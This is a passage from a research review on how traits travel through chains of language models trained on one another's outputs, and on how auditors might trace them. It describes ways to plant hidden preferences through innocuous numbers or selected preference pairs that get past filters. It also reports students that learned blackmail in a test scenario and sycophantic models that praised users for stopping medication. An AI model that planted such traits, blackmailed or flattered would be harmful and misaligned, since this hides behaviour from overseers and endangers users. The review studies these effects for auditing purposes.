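The owl mentions are noisier and leave more room for doubt. Vo and colleagues fitted two curves to them, one that falls to zero and one that levels off at a floor:

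| Curve | Generation 10 | Generation 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.57 × 0.91^k | 22% | 9% |
| 0.23 + 0.44 × 0.73^k | 25% | 23% |

The observed rate at generation ten was 21 percent. The curve with a floor fits the whole path slightly better, even after a penalty for its extra parameter. But each generation trained on the one before, so the ten points are not independent, and the researchers treat the floor only as a hypothesis. Running the lineages to generation 20 could probably distinguish between these two curves, but not between a floor and a still slower decline.

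Counting only owl answers can also miss a preference that has changed into a related one. In generations five and ten, the models preferred another species instead of the owl in 12 of 360 answers. None of the 960 comparison answers from the original model, the teachers, the first students and two control lineages did this. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students can acquire traits other than their teacher's, and that these transfers form clusters of traits. An auditor who tests only for the original trait may therefore overestimate how much the chain has lost.

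### When the probe finds a trait that the answers do not show

Qwen has a default system prompt, an opening instruction that names the model and its maker. Vo and colleagues used it when generating data and training students. When they removed it for testing, the tenth-generation model stopped mentioning owls altogether, but the probe score stayed positive on every question.

| System prompt during testing | Teachers' owl mentions | Generation 1 | Generation 10 | Generation 10 probe, relative to default prompt |
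|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 100% | 55.6% | 21.1% | 1.00 |
| Empty | 80% | 1.1% | 0% | 0.30 |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 97% | – | 1.7% | 0.67 |

Without the default prompt, the first students already mentioned owls in only 2 of 180 answers, so the ten hops did not cause this lack of owl mentions. More likely, the students learned to show the preference only when given the prompt they were trained with. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found the same dependence in one-hop experiments. One Qwen student trained with a ChatGPT system prompt named the wolf 97.9 percent of the time when tested with that prompt, and 0.9 percent of the time when tested with Qwen's own.

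The human rater saw only 15 of the generation-ten answers given without a system prompt, so the keyword count of zero could be missing owl preferences in up to about 20 percent of those answers. A positive probe score is also weak evidence by itself, because students in a fourth lineage, where the trait failed to pass on, still scored 15 to 18 percent of their teacher's value when tested with the default prompt.

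To test whether the students' internal changes could produce the behavior, Vo and colleagues steered the original Qwen model. They took the average difference in activations between a generation-ten student and the original model, measured with the default prompt, and added this vector to the original model's activations as it wrote. With the system prompt removed, the steered model mentioned owls in 18.9 percent of answers, while the students, tested the same way, mentioned none. Steering at the same strength with vectors from the failed lineage, or from a control lineage that never had the trait, produced no mentions of owls.

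The student's internal change is therefore enough to bring out the trait without the system prompt, but the student may not have the full change when the prompt is absent. Its probe score was then only 30 percent of its usual value, so the change may be too weak to affect its answers. The steering was also strong, at 93 percent of the typical size of the activations at that layer. Vo and colleagues didn't test whether removing the vector from a student would remove its preference.

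The probe requires the teachers, which may be what an auditor is trying to find. The steering test requires only the finished model and its base, so an auditor could in principle steer the base with the difference between the two and see which subjects come up unexpectedly. However, this experiment looked only for a trait the researchers already knew about. A simpler precaution is to test a model under the system prompt its developer trained it with. Otherwise a trait could seem to have disappeared while the developer keeps generating data under the prompt that brings it out. Nobody has yet tested whether a model whose answers never show a trait can still pass it on.

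### How the first hop decides the outcome

The three lineages were not a random sample. Vo and colleagues fixed one teacher in advance and chose the other two because most of their number completions passed the filter. The share that passes is called filter retention. Eight teachers trained in the same way, except for the random seed, all mentioned owls in every answer, but their filter retention ranged from 1.5 to 96.5 percent. It was at least 61 percent for six of them and less than 3 percent for the other two.

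The lowest-scoring teacher answered most number prompts with words, so only 444 of its 30,000 examples were usable. Its student mentioned owls in 2 of 60 answers, about the same rate as the original model on the questions used for this comparison. To test whether the small dataset caused this result, the researchers drew three random samples of 444 examples from the data of a teacher whose trait did pass to its student.

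| Training data | Owl mentions |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.5% |
| 444 examples from the failed teacher | 3.3% |
| 444 examples from the successful teacher | 3.9% |
| All of the successful teacher's filtered data | 36.7% |

With so few examples, even the successful teacher's data had almost no effect. Teachers with identical training and behavior can start chains with very different outcomes, because one student gets about 29,000 examples and another gets 444. A developer could compensate by generating more data, so low retention doesn't rule out transfer.

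The number of examples that survive filtering can't fully predict transfer. Another teacher, trained with a larger LoRA adapter, produced 4,467 usable examples, and its student mentioned owls in 1 of 60 answers. With the same number of examples from the successful teacher, students mentioned owls in 15 percent of answers on average. The teacher with the larger adapter had mentioned owls in 83 percent of a sample of its number completions, so the filter may have removed the completions in which the trait was strongest, though this is a guess.

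Above some minimum, additional data may have less effect. The retention rates of the three successful lineages ranged from 66 to 97 percent, but their first students mentioned owls at nearly the same rate. An auditor reconstructing a chain should record both the teacher's prompt and how many examples passed the filter at each hop, because data generated by the same model with the same instruction may have very different effects.

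### How numbers could carry a preference

The theorem of Cloud and colleagues doesn't explain why a preference for owls, in particular, passes through numbers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the instruction to love owls acts much like a steering vector, shifting the teacher's activations in a consistent direction whatever the teacher is writing about. This shift makes the teacher more likely to mention owls in a conversation about animals and slightly changes which digits it chooses in a list of numbers. A student can reproduce those digits by learning the same shift, which then also affects its answers about animals.

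Experiments tested this on both the teacher and the student. Removing the vector from the teacher's activations while it generated numbers eliminated nearly all of the transfer, even though the instruction was still in the prompt. Undoing the student's shift along its learned vector removed more than half of its preference. The account also predicts which traits pass on. With Qwen2.5-7B, adding the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not make the original model favor those animals, and students did not acquire those preferences from numbers.

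This may also be why a shared base matters. A direction that stands for owls in one model may affect digits differently in another, so a student with a different base gains little by learning it. In tests with Qwen and OLMo, each model's vectors helped most reliably to predict its own number sequences.

But a single vector doesn't account for everything. In the experiment with the random neural network, Dubiński and colleagues searched for a steering vector that would give the original model the same skill as the student. On ordinary inputs, the best vector explained 39 percent of the variation and the student explained 38. On inputs outside the usual range, the vector explained only 11 percent and the student 29. The owl lineages fit the steering account well, because their students moved in the teachers' direction and that direction could produce owls. A chain that passes on a complicated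 skill may transmit more than a single vector can represent.

### Does the effect depend on low-rank training?

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is a side effect of LoRA. They trained Qwen and Gemma students with adapters of different ranks, where a higher rank means more trainable parameters. Transfer was weak at the lowest ranks, peaked at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for owls, wolves and eagles, and then fell. The effect disappeared when they trained all the model's parameters. They conclude that subliminal learning is too fragile to be a dependable channel between models.

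Blank and colleagues also found no transfer with full fine-tuning in Qwen, Llama or OLMo, but they interpret the result differently. They think the student learns the teacher's vector under both kinds of training, but more weakly and less consistently under full fine-tuning. They also found that transfer needed an optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter, such as Adam. With plain gradient descent, a few parameters with very large gradients drowned out the signal.

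Later experiments suggest that the amount of data and the learning rate explain much of the disagreement. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate for every rank, but low ranks need larger ones. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) used numbers from a cat-loving teacher and tuned the learning rate separately for each rank. The peak in the middle disappeared, and transfer was strongest at the lowest ranks and fell steadily as rank increased.

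With about 26,000 training examples, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favorite animal 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 different examples, the trait transferred strongly at every rank tested and under full fine-tuning. Repeating a small dataset did not have the same effect, as high-rank students showed less of the trait after 40 passes over 10,000 examples than after two passes over 26,000. Plain gradient descent also transferred the trait once there was enough varied data.

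Feng and colleagues propose that a student with many parameters and few examples can memorize the numbers. A small adapter, or a large and varied dataset, pushes the student toward a simpler solution that fits all the numbers at once, and the teacher's preference is part of that solution. In support of this, penalizing large parameter changes made rank-256 students acquire the trait about as strongly as rank-8 students did without a penalty.

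This is good evidence against the claim that subliminal learning exists only with LoRA. It doesn't show that transfer is common in ordinary training, because Feng and colleagues reported results at the learning rate that gave the strongest trait, and a developer would choose the rate for other reasons. We also can't infer much from it about long chains under full fine-tuning, since all ten generations of the owl lineages used rank-16 adapters on the attention layers alone. If each fully fine-tuned student needs hundreds of thousands of examples to acquire the trait, one generation trained on a small dataset could stop it from being passed on.

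### Ordinary language and other model families

Number lists are a poor test of whether traits can pass between unrelated models, because a digit's associations may differ from one model to the next, while those of ordinary words are more widely shared. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, Gemma 3 12B answered everyday questions while trying to convey a liking for Catholicism, the United Kingdom, New York City, Stalin or Ronald Reagan. The researchers removed answers that referred to the target, then had another model discard anything that might hint at it. Students built on Qwen and OLMo still came to favor the target, and Qwen3 14B seemed about as susceptible as Gemma.

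Some of the filtered answers still hint faintly at the trait. The teacher that favored Catholicism, for example, answered "Gold" when asked for a color that conveys joy. When a reader tested the datasets on Claude Opus 4.5, it identified the UK and New York City and guessed Russia for Stalin, but missed the other two. According to Feng and colleagues, follow-up studies attribute the transfer between models to such traces. If so, this is a different phenomenon from the owl numbers, and a good enough filter might stop it. The traits also drifted. Some students trained on the Stalin data preferred Lenin, and heavier filtering of the Catholicism data led to students that favored Eastern Orthodoxy.

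A model can even pass on a trait without writing any of the training text. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, start with an existing preference dataset, in which each prompt p has a preferred response r⁺ and a rejected response r⁻. They score each pair with a model that receives a system prompt s, such as an instruction to love owls:

w = [log P(r⁺ | p, s) − log P(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log P(r⁺ | p) − log P(r⁻ | p)]

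The score is high if the system prompt makes the model favor r⁺ over r⁻ more than it would without the prompt. The researchers keep the highest-scoring pairs and train a student on them without the system prompt. Depending on the prompt, students acquired a preference, took on a different persona, or answered in a language absent from the data. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* reports that the same selected pairs worked on models with different architectures.

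Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, explain this with a geometric picture. Each training example pushes the model slightly in some direction, and most examples have a small positive or negative component along the direction that stands for loving owls. In a random selection these components mostly cancel out, but in a biased selection they add up. Suppose the average push toward owls is m and the pushes vary with standard deviation s. After n independent examples, the total push is nm and the random variation is s√n, so the ratio of signal to noise is

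√n × m / s

If m is a hundredth of s, the ratio is 0.2 for 444 examples, 1 for 10,000 and 7 for 500,000. Real training is more complicated, but the formula fits the finding that 444 examples transmitted almost none of the trait, while large, varied datasets transmitted it even under full fine-tuning. This account also predicts that traits transfer between models to the extent that the models represent prompts and responses in similar ways.

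A model used only as a filter or judge is therefore a possible source of a trait. The data it selects may also contain clues to the instruction behind the selection. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes SALVE, a method that uses preference pairs chosen this way to search for prompts that reflect the hidden trait. For data selected with a malicious persona, one recovered prompt described the model's purpose as causing maximum suffering. If such a method also worked on data from later generations, an auditor could recover something close to the original instruction without access to the first teacher.

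The experiments with ordinary language cover only one hop, and the ten-generation experiment never changes the base model. In a chain where models from different families train one another, a trait transmitted through digits would probably disappear at the first change of family. A trait transmitted through ordinary words could survive more hops, but how much of it would remain after each hop is unknown.

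## How openly expressed traits change when models train on their predecessors' outputs

Most traits are easier to see in the training text than the owl preference, which passed through number lists that never mentioned owls. A sycophantic model, for example, writes flattering answers, and the next model learns from them. The trait might weaken slightly with each new model, or it might grow stronger.

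Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, followed seven traits to find out. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further, which is roughly what they found. The traits were a mystical, effusive tone ("bliss"), superstitious optimism ("lucky"), sycophancy, hopelessness, misanthropy, pessimism about NVIDIA's stock, and misalignment, which here meant reckless advice such as putting a whole bonus into one start-up. In the supervised fine-tuning experiments, the procedure was:

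1. Fine-tune an initial model on a small set of model-written examples of the trait. The result is the seed model.
2. Have the seed model answer open-ended prompts about work, health and other personal decisions.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the initial model on those answers.
4. Have the new model answer prompts, and return to step 3.

Each cycle is one hop, and every model restarts from base, as in the owl lineages.

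GPT-4o-mini acted as judge, scoring each model's answers to 12 questions from 1 to 100 for the trait and again for coherence. Each score is an average weighted by the judge's probabilities, so a judge that was evenly split between 70 and 80 would give 75. For the trait score s, the change since the seed model is

Δ_j = s(M_j) − s(M_seed)

where M_j is the model after cycle j. A run counts as amplification if Δ_j is at least 15 in any cycle from the fourth on. Roe and colleagues chose 15 points to stay above the noise in the judge's scores. The rule is generous in that a single high cycle is enough, but a seed model that already scores above 85 can never meet it.

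### Supervised fine-tuning mostly preserves a trait or loses it

With enough data, traits held steady. Qwen3-4B models seeded with bliss kept about the same score when they trained on 250 or 1,000 answers per cycle, and in some runs the trait lasted at least 20 cycles without getting stronger. The owl preference that Vo and colleagues passed through number lists fell to about a fifth of its original rate over ten cycles. The experiments differ too much to compare directly, but answers that openly show a trait give each student examples to copy.

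The results were erratic when there was very little data. A model seeded with 24 lucky examples and trained on 30 or 40 answers per cycle became luckier over time. With 26 seed examples, the trait almost vanished by the sixth cycle.

Chance may explain this reversal just as well as the two extra examples do. Roe and colleagues reran the lucky cases 20 times from the original seed models, changing only the random seeds of the later cycles, and none of the reruns amplified the trait. Across all the traits they tried to replicate, 43 of 170 such reruns showed amplification, and hopelessness was the most repeatable trait.

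When they also retrained the seed model, only 1 of 170 did, partly because the seed models were hard to reproduce. For hopelessness, going from 14 to 16 examples took the seed model from barely showing the trait to scoring about 40, so a retrained seed model often had almost no trait to amplify.

Roe and colleagues also trained models on free-form documents, as a small-scale stand-in for pre-training on web text. Each generation of models continued neutral openings such as "Teenager wins national science competition", and the next generation trained on those documents. The trait amplified in only 12 of 270 trials: five for bliss, five for pessimism about NVIDIA and two for misalignment. In Qwen3-32B, bliss and misalignment grew when each cycle used 30 documents, but held steady or decayed when each used 50.

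Amplified models usually became less coherent. The model with the strongest "lucky" trait wrote little except emojis, and some models with a "hopeless" trait kept repeating "I'm sorry". A developer would notice this and be unlikely to use such a model as a generator. Sycophancy was a worrying exception, because some sycophantic models stayed fluent while praising users for stopping their medication or replacing surgery with essential oils.

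According to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), Ren and colleagues proved in 2024 that repeated self-training steadily amplifies a model's prior biases, provided that learning from examples in a prompt approximates Bayesian inference. The prior is whatever tendencies each new learner starts with. When every model restarts from the same base, those are the base model's tendencies, which don't include a trait that came from a few seed examples. The theorem would then predict a drift back toward the base, as happened in the runs that decayed, even though it seems to conflict with these results. It also suggests that a strong trait at the end of a long chain may have come from the shared starting weights instead of the first prompt.

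### Why continual preference optimization amplifies traits

The main exception was direct preference optimization (DPO). Roe and colleagues paired a chosen response from the latest model with a rejected response from the initial model, as if users always preferred the newest model's style. In the continual version, where each cycle continued from the previous model's weights, bliss grew strongly, the lucky trait grew or held in most settings, misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment barely changed. Traits mostly did not grow when each cycle restarted from the base model.

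A simplified calculation shows why the starting weights matter so much. Let a_j be the difference in the trait between model j and the initial model. Suppose one cycle of training shifts the trait by a fraction s of the gap between the chosen and rejected responses. That gap is a_(j−1), because the chosen responses come from model j−1 and the rejected ones from the initial model. The result is

continuing from the previous model: a_j = a_(j−1) + s·a_(j−1) = (1 + s)·a_(j−1)

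restarting from base: a_j = s·a_(j−1)

If s is 0.5, four cycles multiply the trait by about 5 in the continual version and by 0.06 with restarts. Restarting can amplify a trait only if s is above 1, meaning a single round of training overshoots the model that wrote the chosen responses. This fits the one restart configuration that amplified the trait, which combined a large dataset with a learning rate that never fell. Even in that configuration, the scores stopped rising after the second cycle, which the formula doesn't explain. Supervised fine-tuning has no rejected response to move away from. It trains the student to match the previous model, so a perfect student would have the trait to the same degree and an imperfect one would usually have less.

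Continuing from the previous weights doesn't seem to be enough by itself to amplify a trait. In a test with Qwen3-4B, Roe and colleagues trained one model repeatedly on its own documents without restarting and found no significant amplification. The growth under DPO probably requires both inherited weights and preference pairs that keep pushing the model in the same direction. The rejected responses don't have to come from the initial model, since the lucky trait also grew when they came from the model two cycles back.

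Amplification under DPO is also harder to notice because the judge's coherence scores stayed fairly high in most runs, although sentences became much shorter. Companies that repeatedly update a model on user ratings could therefore strengthen a trait such as sycophancy without making the model look broken. But these experiments used small datasets, models from only two families, and users who never tire of a trait, so they don't show how often this happens in commercial training.

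### Why the last model's score does not reveal the strength at the origin

Suppose an auditor finds that the last model in a chain scores 80 for sycophancy. The first generator might have scored 80 and passed the trait on unchanged. It might have scored 95, and the trait partly faded along the chain. Or it might have scored 25, and a later preference stage raised the score to 80.

What the final score reveals about the original score depends on the training method at each hop. If every hop used supervised fine-tuning with plenty of data and restarted from base, amplification is unlikely, and the final score is a rough lower limit on the original. If any hop included continual preference optimization, the final score sets no such limit. In the lucky and bliss runs, the early models scored about the same as the initial model, but some later ones reached extreme levels. An auditor who tested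 only the early models would have concluded that they lacked the trait, even though the preference pairs that started its growth had already been used in training.

Random variation could also lead two chains with the same seed model, amount of data and settings to very different final scores. An auditor with a complete record of the training setup therefore might not be able to work out the first model's score from the last model's.

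### Repeated selection by users and developers

A developer can also strengthen a trait without using preference optimization, simply by selecting which outputs the next model trains on. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyzed a loop in which a user sees K outputs and picks one. Each output x has a reward r(x), and the user picks it with probability proportional to e^r(x). The next model trains on the picks. When K is large, one round gives

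p_(t+1)(x) ∝ p_t(x)·e^r(x)

where p_t(x) is the probability that the model produces x after t rounds. After t rounds from the original model p_0, this becomes

p_t(x) ∝ p_0(x)·e^(t·r(x))

After t rounds of selection, the distribution is the same one that reinforcement learning from human feedback would produce if it started from the original model and penalized drift from that model with weight 1/t. Each additional round therefore acts like weakening the penalty.

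For example, suppose users slightly prefer flattering answers, with a reward one point higher than that of other answers. The odds of flattery then grow by a factor of e, about 2.7, in every round:

| Rounds of selection | Flattery, starting from 1% | Flattery, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 5 | 60% | 94% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 99.96% |

A tenfold difference in flattery between the starting models almost disappears after ten rounds of training. Someone who measured only the final models could not tell which had started with more.

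In most products, more than one party does the selecting. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Game*, model an Owner, who chooses the outputs the model trains on, and a Public, whose sharing and upvoting decide which outputs enter the next dataset. The long-run result depends on how far their favorite outputs overlap:

- **Same favorites.** Only those outputs survive, and everything else disappears exponentially fast.
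- **Some shared favorites.** Only the shared ones survive. Content that just one side values disappears.
- **No shared favorites.** The Owner's favorites survive, and the Public's preferences decide which of them remain.

The surviving set keeps its original proportions. If two greetings are equally popular but the first model used one three times as often as the other, the last model will too. In theory, then, traits that nobody selects for or against reveal more about the origin than popular traits do, although the theory assumes that each model learns its training data perfectly.

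Falahati and colleagues also prove that when the two parties' favorites differ, no process of this kind can simultaneously keep content that only one party values, give both parties equal influence, and produce a result that doesn't depend on the starting model. Dependence on the starting model helps tracing because some information about the origin can survive.

The claim that the Owner wins when there are no shared favorites is less secure. In the large-K formula, the Owner and the Public each multiply an output's probability by their own factor, and the order doesn't matter. If the next round started entirely from the Public's selection, the process would favor outputs with the highest combined reward, whoever chose first. The Owner's advantage must therefore depend on other features of the model, such as the Public's choices being added to an existing dataset instead of replacing it.

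A test with GPT-2 leaves this question open too. The Owner and the Public selected sentences by length, and the model trained on the selection. When both had a target of four words, the average length reached four within ten rounds. When their targets didn't overlap, the average settled at around four words. The paper gives the Owner's target in that case as one to three words in one place and three to four in another, so the result might match the Owner's target or be a compromise between the two.

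Real preferences also change as people get used to what models write. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when users' preferences drift toward the model's outputs. If training uses only selected synthetic data, an output that starts with a large enough advantage displaces all others. But if every round mixes in enough data from a fixed reference source, the system reaches the same final state from any starting point. We could then learn something about the reference data and the users from the last model, but nothing about the first model. Going by the sensitivity bound in the paper's proof, this shared final state is guaranteed only when synthetic data makes up less than about a sixth of the mixture, though it may also occur with a larger share.

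### Model collapse

When models train on earlier models' outputs, they can lose quality and diversity, starting with rare content, even when nobody selects against that content. This is called model collapse, and *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known account of it. Part of the cause is sampling. If a habit appears in a fraction π of a model's answers, a dataset of n answers will contain no example of it with probability (1 − π)^n. A habit found in one answer in 10,000 has about a 61 percent chance of being missing from 5,000 answers, which leaves the next model no example to learn from. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, trained simple word-counting models on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, then on their own output. After 12 generations, the training text contained only 20 percent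 as many rare words as at the start, exactly as chance predicted. Replacing a tenth of each generation's text with fresh human writing raised this to 49 percent. A small pretrained language model kept 59 percent over ten generations, where chance predicted 33 percent, probably because every generation restarted from weights that already contained many of the words.

Counting how often something appears can miss the loss of its most typical examples. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, trained image models on a mixture of real images and their predecessors' outputs. After six rounds, a classifier still labeled more than a fifth of the images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57 percent of their original share. Similarly, a text model could hedge as often as its ancestor did, but no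 longer on the questions it can't answer.

### Censorship that did not reach the student

Roe and colleagues gave their models a trait on purpose, whereas Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, tested one that a widely used teacher already had. They work at CTGT, a company that builds AI models for finance. The teacher, DeepSeek V4 Flash, often declines to answer questions about politically sensitive Chinese topics or softens its answers. They trained a student, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, on the teacher's financial reasoning, then checked whether the student had picked up the censorship.

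The test used 152 pairs of questions, each matching a sensitive Chinese topic with a similar event elsewhere. One pair, for example, covered the famine of the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor in Ukraine. Four models from different American companies scored each answer for censorship. The difference in scores within a pair separates censorship of Chinese topics from a general reluctance to discuss massacres or famines.

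On the 76 most political pairs, the teacher's gap was 45 points, compared with 0.4 for the original GPT-OSS model and −1.4 for the student trained on DeepSeek's reasoning. Over all 152 pairs, which included economic events such as a freeze on bank deposits, the teacher's gap was 32 points, and the student's was again close to the original model's.

This is good evidence that the student did not acquire much of the teacher's censorship in this setup, but weaker evidence about distillation in general. The training data covered only financial reasoning, which seldom calls for an answer about Tiananmen or Taiwan. The student had also finished its own post-training, so it already had a way of answering political questions, and the new data contained little that would change it.

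CTGT also has a commercial interest in the result. The page that reports it promotes the company's own finance models, and the finding makes distilling from cheap Chinese models look safer. But CTGT published the questions, scoring instructions and models, so others can check the work. Semafor's headline, *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, is misleading because the student model never had the censorship, so the experiment didn't remove it from any model.

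### What decides whether a trait crosses a hop

In another experiment, Chinese censorship did pass to a student. Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, had Qwen3.5-9B answer about 20,000 ordinary prompts and trained a Llama base model with 3 billion parameters on the answers, after removing the four examples that a classifier flagged as sensitive for China. The student still denied about 35 percent of the documented facts in a set of questions about topics such as Tiananmen, compared with 1 percent for the Llama model without this training and 44 percent for the teacher. Qwen and Llama are unrelated families, so this is unlikely to be the kind of subliminal learning that needs a shared base.

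Several differences between the experiments could explain why CTGT found nothing. Conmy's prompts covered many subjects, including ordinary political questions, and Qwen's answers to those may have carried some of its attitudes. Conmy's student was also a small base model with no settled way of answering, trained at a high learning rate. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so neither result shows how much censorship a typical student would inherit.

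Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* separates the effect of the prompts from that of the teacher. The researchers trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's training data, using answers from different teachers. The student doubted that the year was 2026 and blackmailed people in a contrived test scenario when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it mostly did neither when trained on the answers originally used for Olmo. Its tendency to express distress when repeatedly told it was wrong fell with any teacher once Olmo's prompts replaced Gemini's own. Olmo's prompts may never have elicited distress, in which case changing the teacher would make little difference.

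Doubts about the date rose steadily with the share of Gemini answers in the mixture, but it took fewer of these answers to raise the blackmail rate. Using them for 89 of the 10,000 prompts, all involving refusals by one of the models, was enough. An auditor therefore can't assume that a teacher model that wrote 1 percent of the data contributed 1 percent of a trait.

Filters that remove visible examples of a trait often fail to stop a student model from learning it. When Google DeepMind deleted the 5 to 10 percent of prompts most closely linked to each trait, blackmail and doubts about the date hardly changed. When it kept those prompts but used Olmo's answers, both traits largely disappeared. This is probably because the student can infer the missing behavior from the teacher's remaining answers after deletion, whereas replacement answers teach it a different behavior.

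Conmy found the same pattern with a Gemma teacher and a Nemotron student. Training raised the student's blackmail rate from about 5 to 26 percent. Deleting the 844 prompts that involved role-play left the rate at 26 percent, but replacing the answers to those prompts with another model's lowered it to 9 percent. The same Gemma teacher passed on almost no blackmail to a student built from a Qwen base model, so the effect depends on the student as well as the data.

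A filter can also change traits it wasn't meant to affect. Many developers keep the synthetic text to which a model assigns the highest probability, assuming that improbable text is poor. In an experiment by Le, the small pretrained model kept only 5 percent of its rare words after ten generations of this filtering, compared with 57 percent when a random half of the text was discarded. An unusual habit of speech could disappear the same way, even if nobody considered it a fault.

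The training method also determines how long a trait outlasts the data that taught it. Le trained chains of models on facts about invented people, with 30 percent fresh text in each generation. When the facts stayed the same, models that inherited their predecessor's weights answered 65 percent of questions correctly, compared with 19 percent for models that restarted from the original weights. When 40 percent of the facts changed every generation, the models with inherited weights gave outdated answers for 21 percent of the people, compared with 8 percent for those that restarted. A trait in a model whose weights have been passed down through many generations may therefore come from data that its developer stopped using several generations ago.

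## Calculating an upstream example's influence across several training stages

The most direct way to measure a training example's contribution is to retrain without it. In a chain, that means retraining every later model as well, once for each example being tested. Influence functions instead estimate the result from existing models by calculating how a model would change if one example counted slightly less. The standard version covers a single training run. Researchers have extended it to models that inherit weights, but a chain of generators also needs a way to trace influence through the text that one model generates to train the next.

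### One training stage

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Attribution*, give the usual derivation. Suppose training has found the parameters θ that minimize L, the average loss over n examples. We add a small extra weight ε to one example, whose loss has gradient g, and work out how far the minimum moves:

1. At the original minimum, the gradient of L is zero, because no small change in the parameters would lower the loss.
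2. At the new minimum, θ + Δ, the gradient of L plus εg must be zero.
3. For a small move, the gradient of L at the new point is about HΔ. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction.
4. Therefore HΔ + εg = 0, which gives Δ = −εH⁻¹g.

Removing the example takes away its share of the average, so ε is −1/n. If f is a measured behavior, such as a hedging rate, its predicted change is

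change in f ≈ (1/n) ∇f · H⁻¹g

A model with one parameter illustrates the formula. The model estimates the share of answers that should hedge, and 30 of its 100 training answers do. Its loss is half the squared error, so its best estimate is 0.30 and H is 1. For one of the hedging answers, g is 0.30 − 1 = −0.70, and the formula predicts that removing that answer will lower the estimate by 0.0070. The exact new estimate is 29/99, which is 0.0071 lower than 0.30.

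In a real network, H⁻¹ greatly affects how far one example can move the model. An example can hardly move it in a direction that the other examples constrain tightly, because the curvature there is high, but the same gradient moves it much further in a direction they leave almost free.

### When the next model starts from the same weights

*Multi-Stage Influence Function* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2020) was the first paper to trace a fine-tuned model's predictions back to its pre-training data this way. Real networks have many good solutions, and fine-tuning tends to end at one near the starting weights. The paper represents this by adding a penalty to the fine-tuning loss for moving away from the pre-trained weights. Without the penalty, if fine-tuning had only one best solution, it would reach that solution from any starting weights, and the pre-training data would have no influence.

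With a penalty of α/2 times the squared distance, a small shift in the pre-trained weights, Δ_pre, shifts the fine-tuned weights by

Δ_fine = α(H_fine + α)⁻¹ Δ_pre

where H_fine is the curvature of the fine-tuning loss. In a direction with curvature h, the fraction α/(h + α) passes on. If α is 1, a direction with curvature 0.1 keeps 91 percent of the shift and one with curvature 9 keeps 10 percent. A weight link therefore preserves best whatever the later training data does not test.

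Chen and colleagues reported that their predicted scores correlated well with the actual effects of changing the pre-training data. Their language experiments, however, froze the pre-trained model and trained only a classifier on top of it. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, extended the method to language models in which fine-tuning changes all the parameters. Combining the two stages gives

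influence = α ∇f · (H_fine + α)⁻¹ H_pre⁻¹ g

Bao and colleagues drop the leading α, since it doesn't change the ranking of pre-training examples. An auditor comparing influence across several hops has to keep it, or the scores at different hops will be on different scales.

H has a row and a column for each parameter, so no computer could store it for a model with billions of parameters. Bao and colleagues used EK-FAC, which handles each weight matrix separately and approximates its curvature with two much smaller matrices, one for the inputs to the layer and one for the gradients at its outputs. The results take up about three to five times as much space as the weights.

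Bao and colleagues first tested the approximation on a single training stage, using a small language model with about 1.6 million parameters. For each of ten test texts, several methods ranked 500 training examples by influence:

| Method | Rank correlation with reference | Preparation | Time per test text |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.61 | 1.2 hours | 3.6 seconds |
| LiSSA (iterative approximation) | 0.52 | none | 1.25 hours |
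| Dot product of the two gradients | 0.22 | none | 5.8 seconds |
| TRAK (models trained on random subsets) | 0.01 | 18.6 hours | 0.05 seconds |

The reference was a slower numerical solution of the same influence equation, which took about 15 minutes per text. The table is therefore good evidence that EK-FAC approximates that solution efficiently, but no evidence that the solution predicts what retraining would do.

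They then applied the multi-stage version to BLOOMZ-560m, a fine-tuned model, and tried to find the sentences that state the facts behind its answers. The multi-stage version outperformed the one-stage version and a search for overlapping words, but only with a small damping term, a constant added to the curvature to keep its inverse stable. Even the best results were far from perfect. Their results gave stronger support to the assumption that fine-tuned weights stay close to the original ones. In the two pairs of models they checked, the weights had moved by no more than 8 percent of their original size.

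In another test, dolly-v2-3b, a three-billion-parameter model, answered that fortune cookies originated in China. The Wikipedia article with the highest influence score states that they are not a tradition in China and describes a similar cookie from nineteenth-century Kyoto. The article is on the right subject, but Bao and colleagues had already narrowed the candidates to texts with a similar meaning. It also contradicts the answer, so a high score doesn't show that the model learned its claim from that text.

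These formulas cover only influence that passes through weights. If a student's initial weights were not influenced by the generator, the generator's training data can affect the student only through the text the generator produced, and the formulas have no term for that text.

### When the next model trains on generated text

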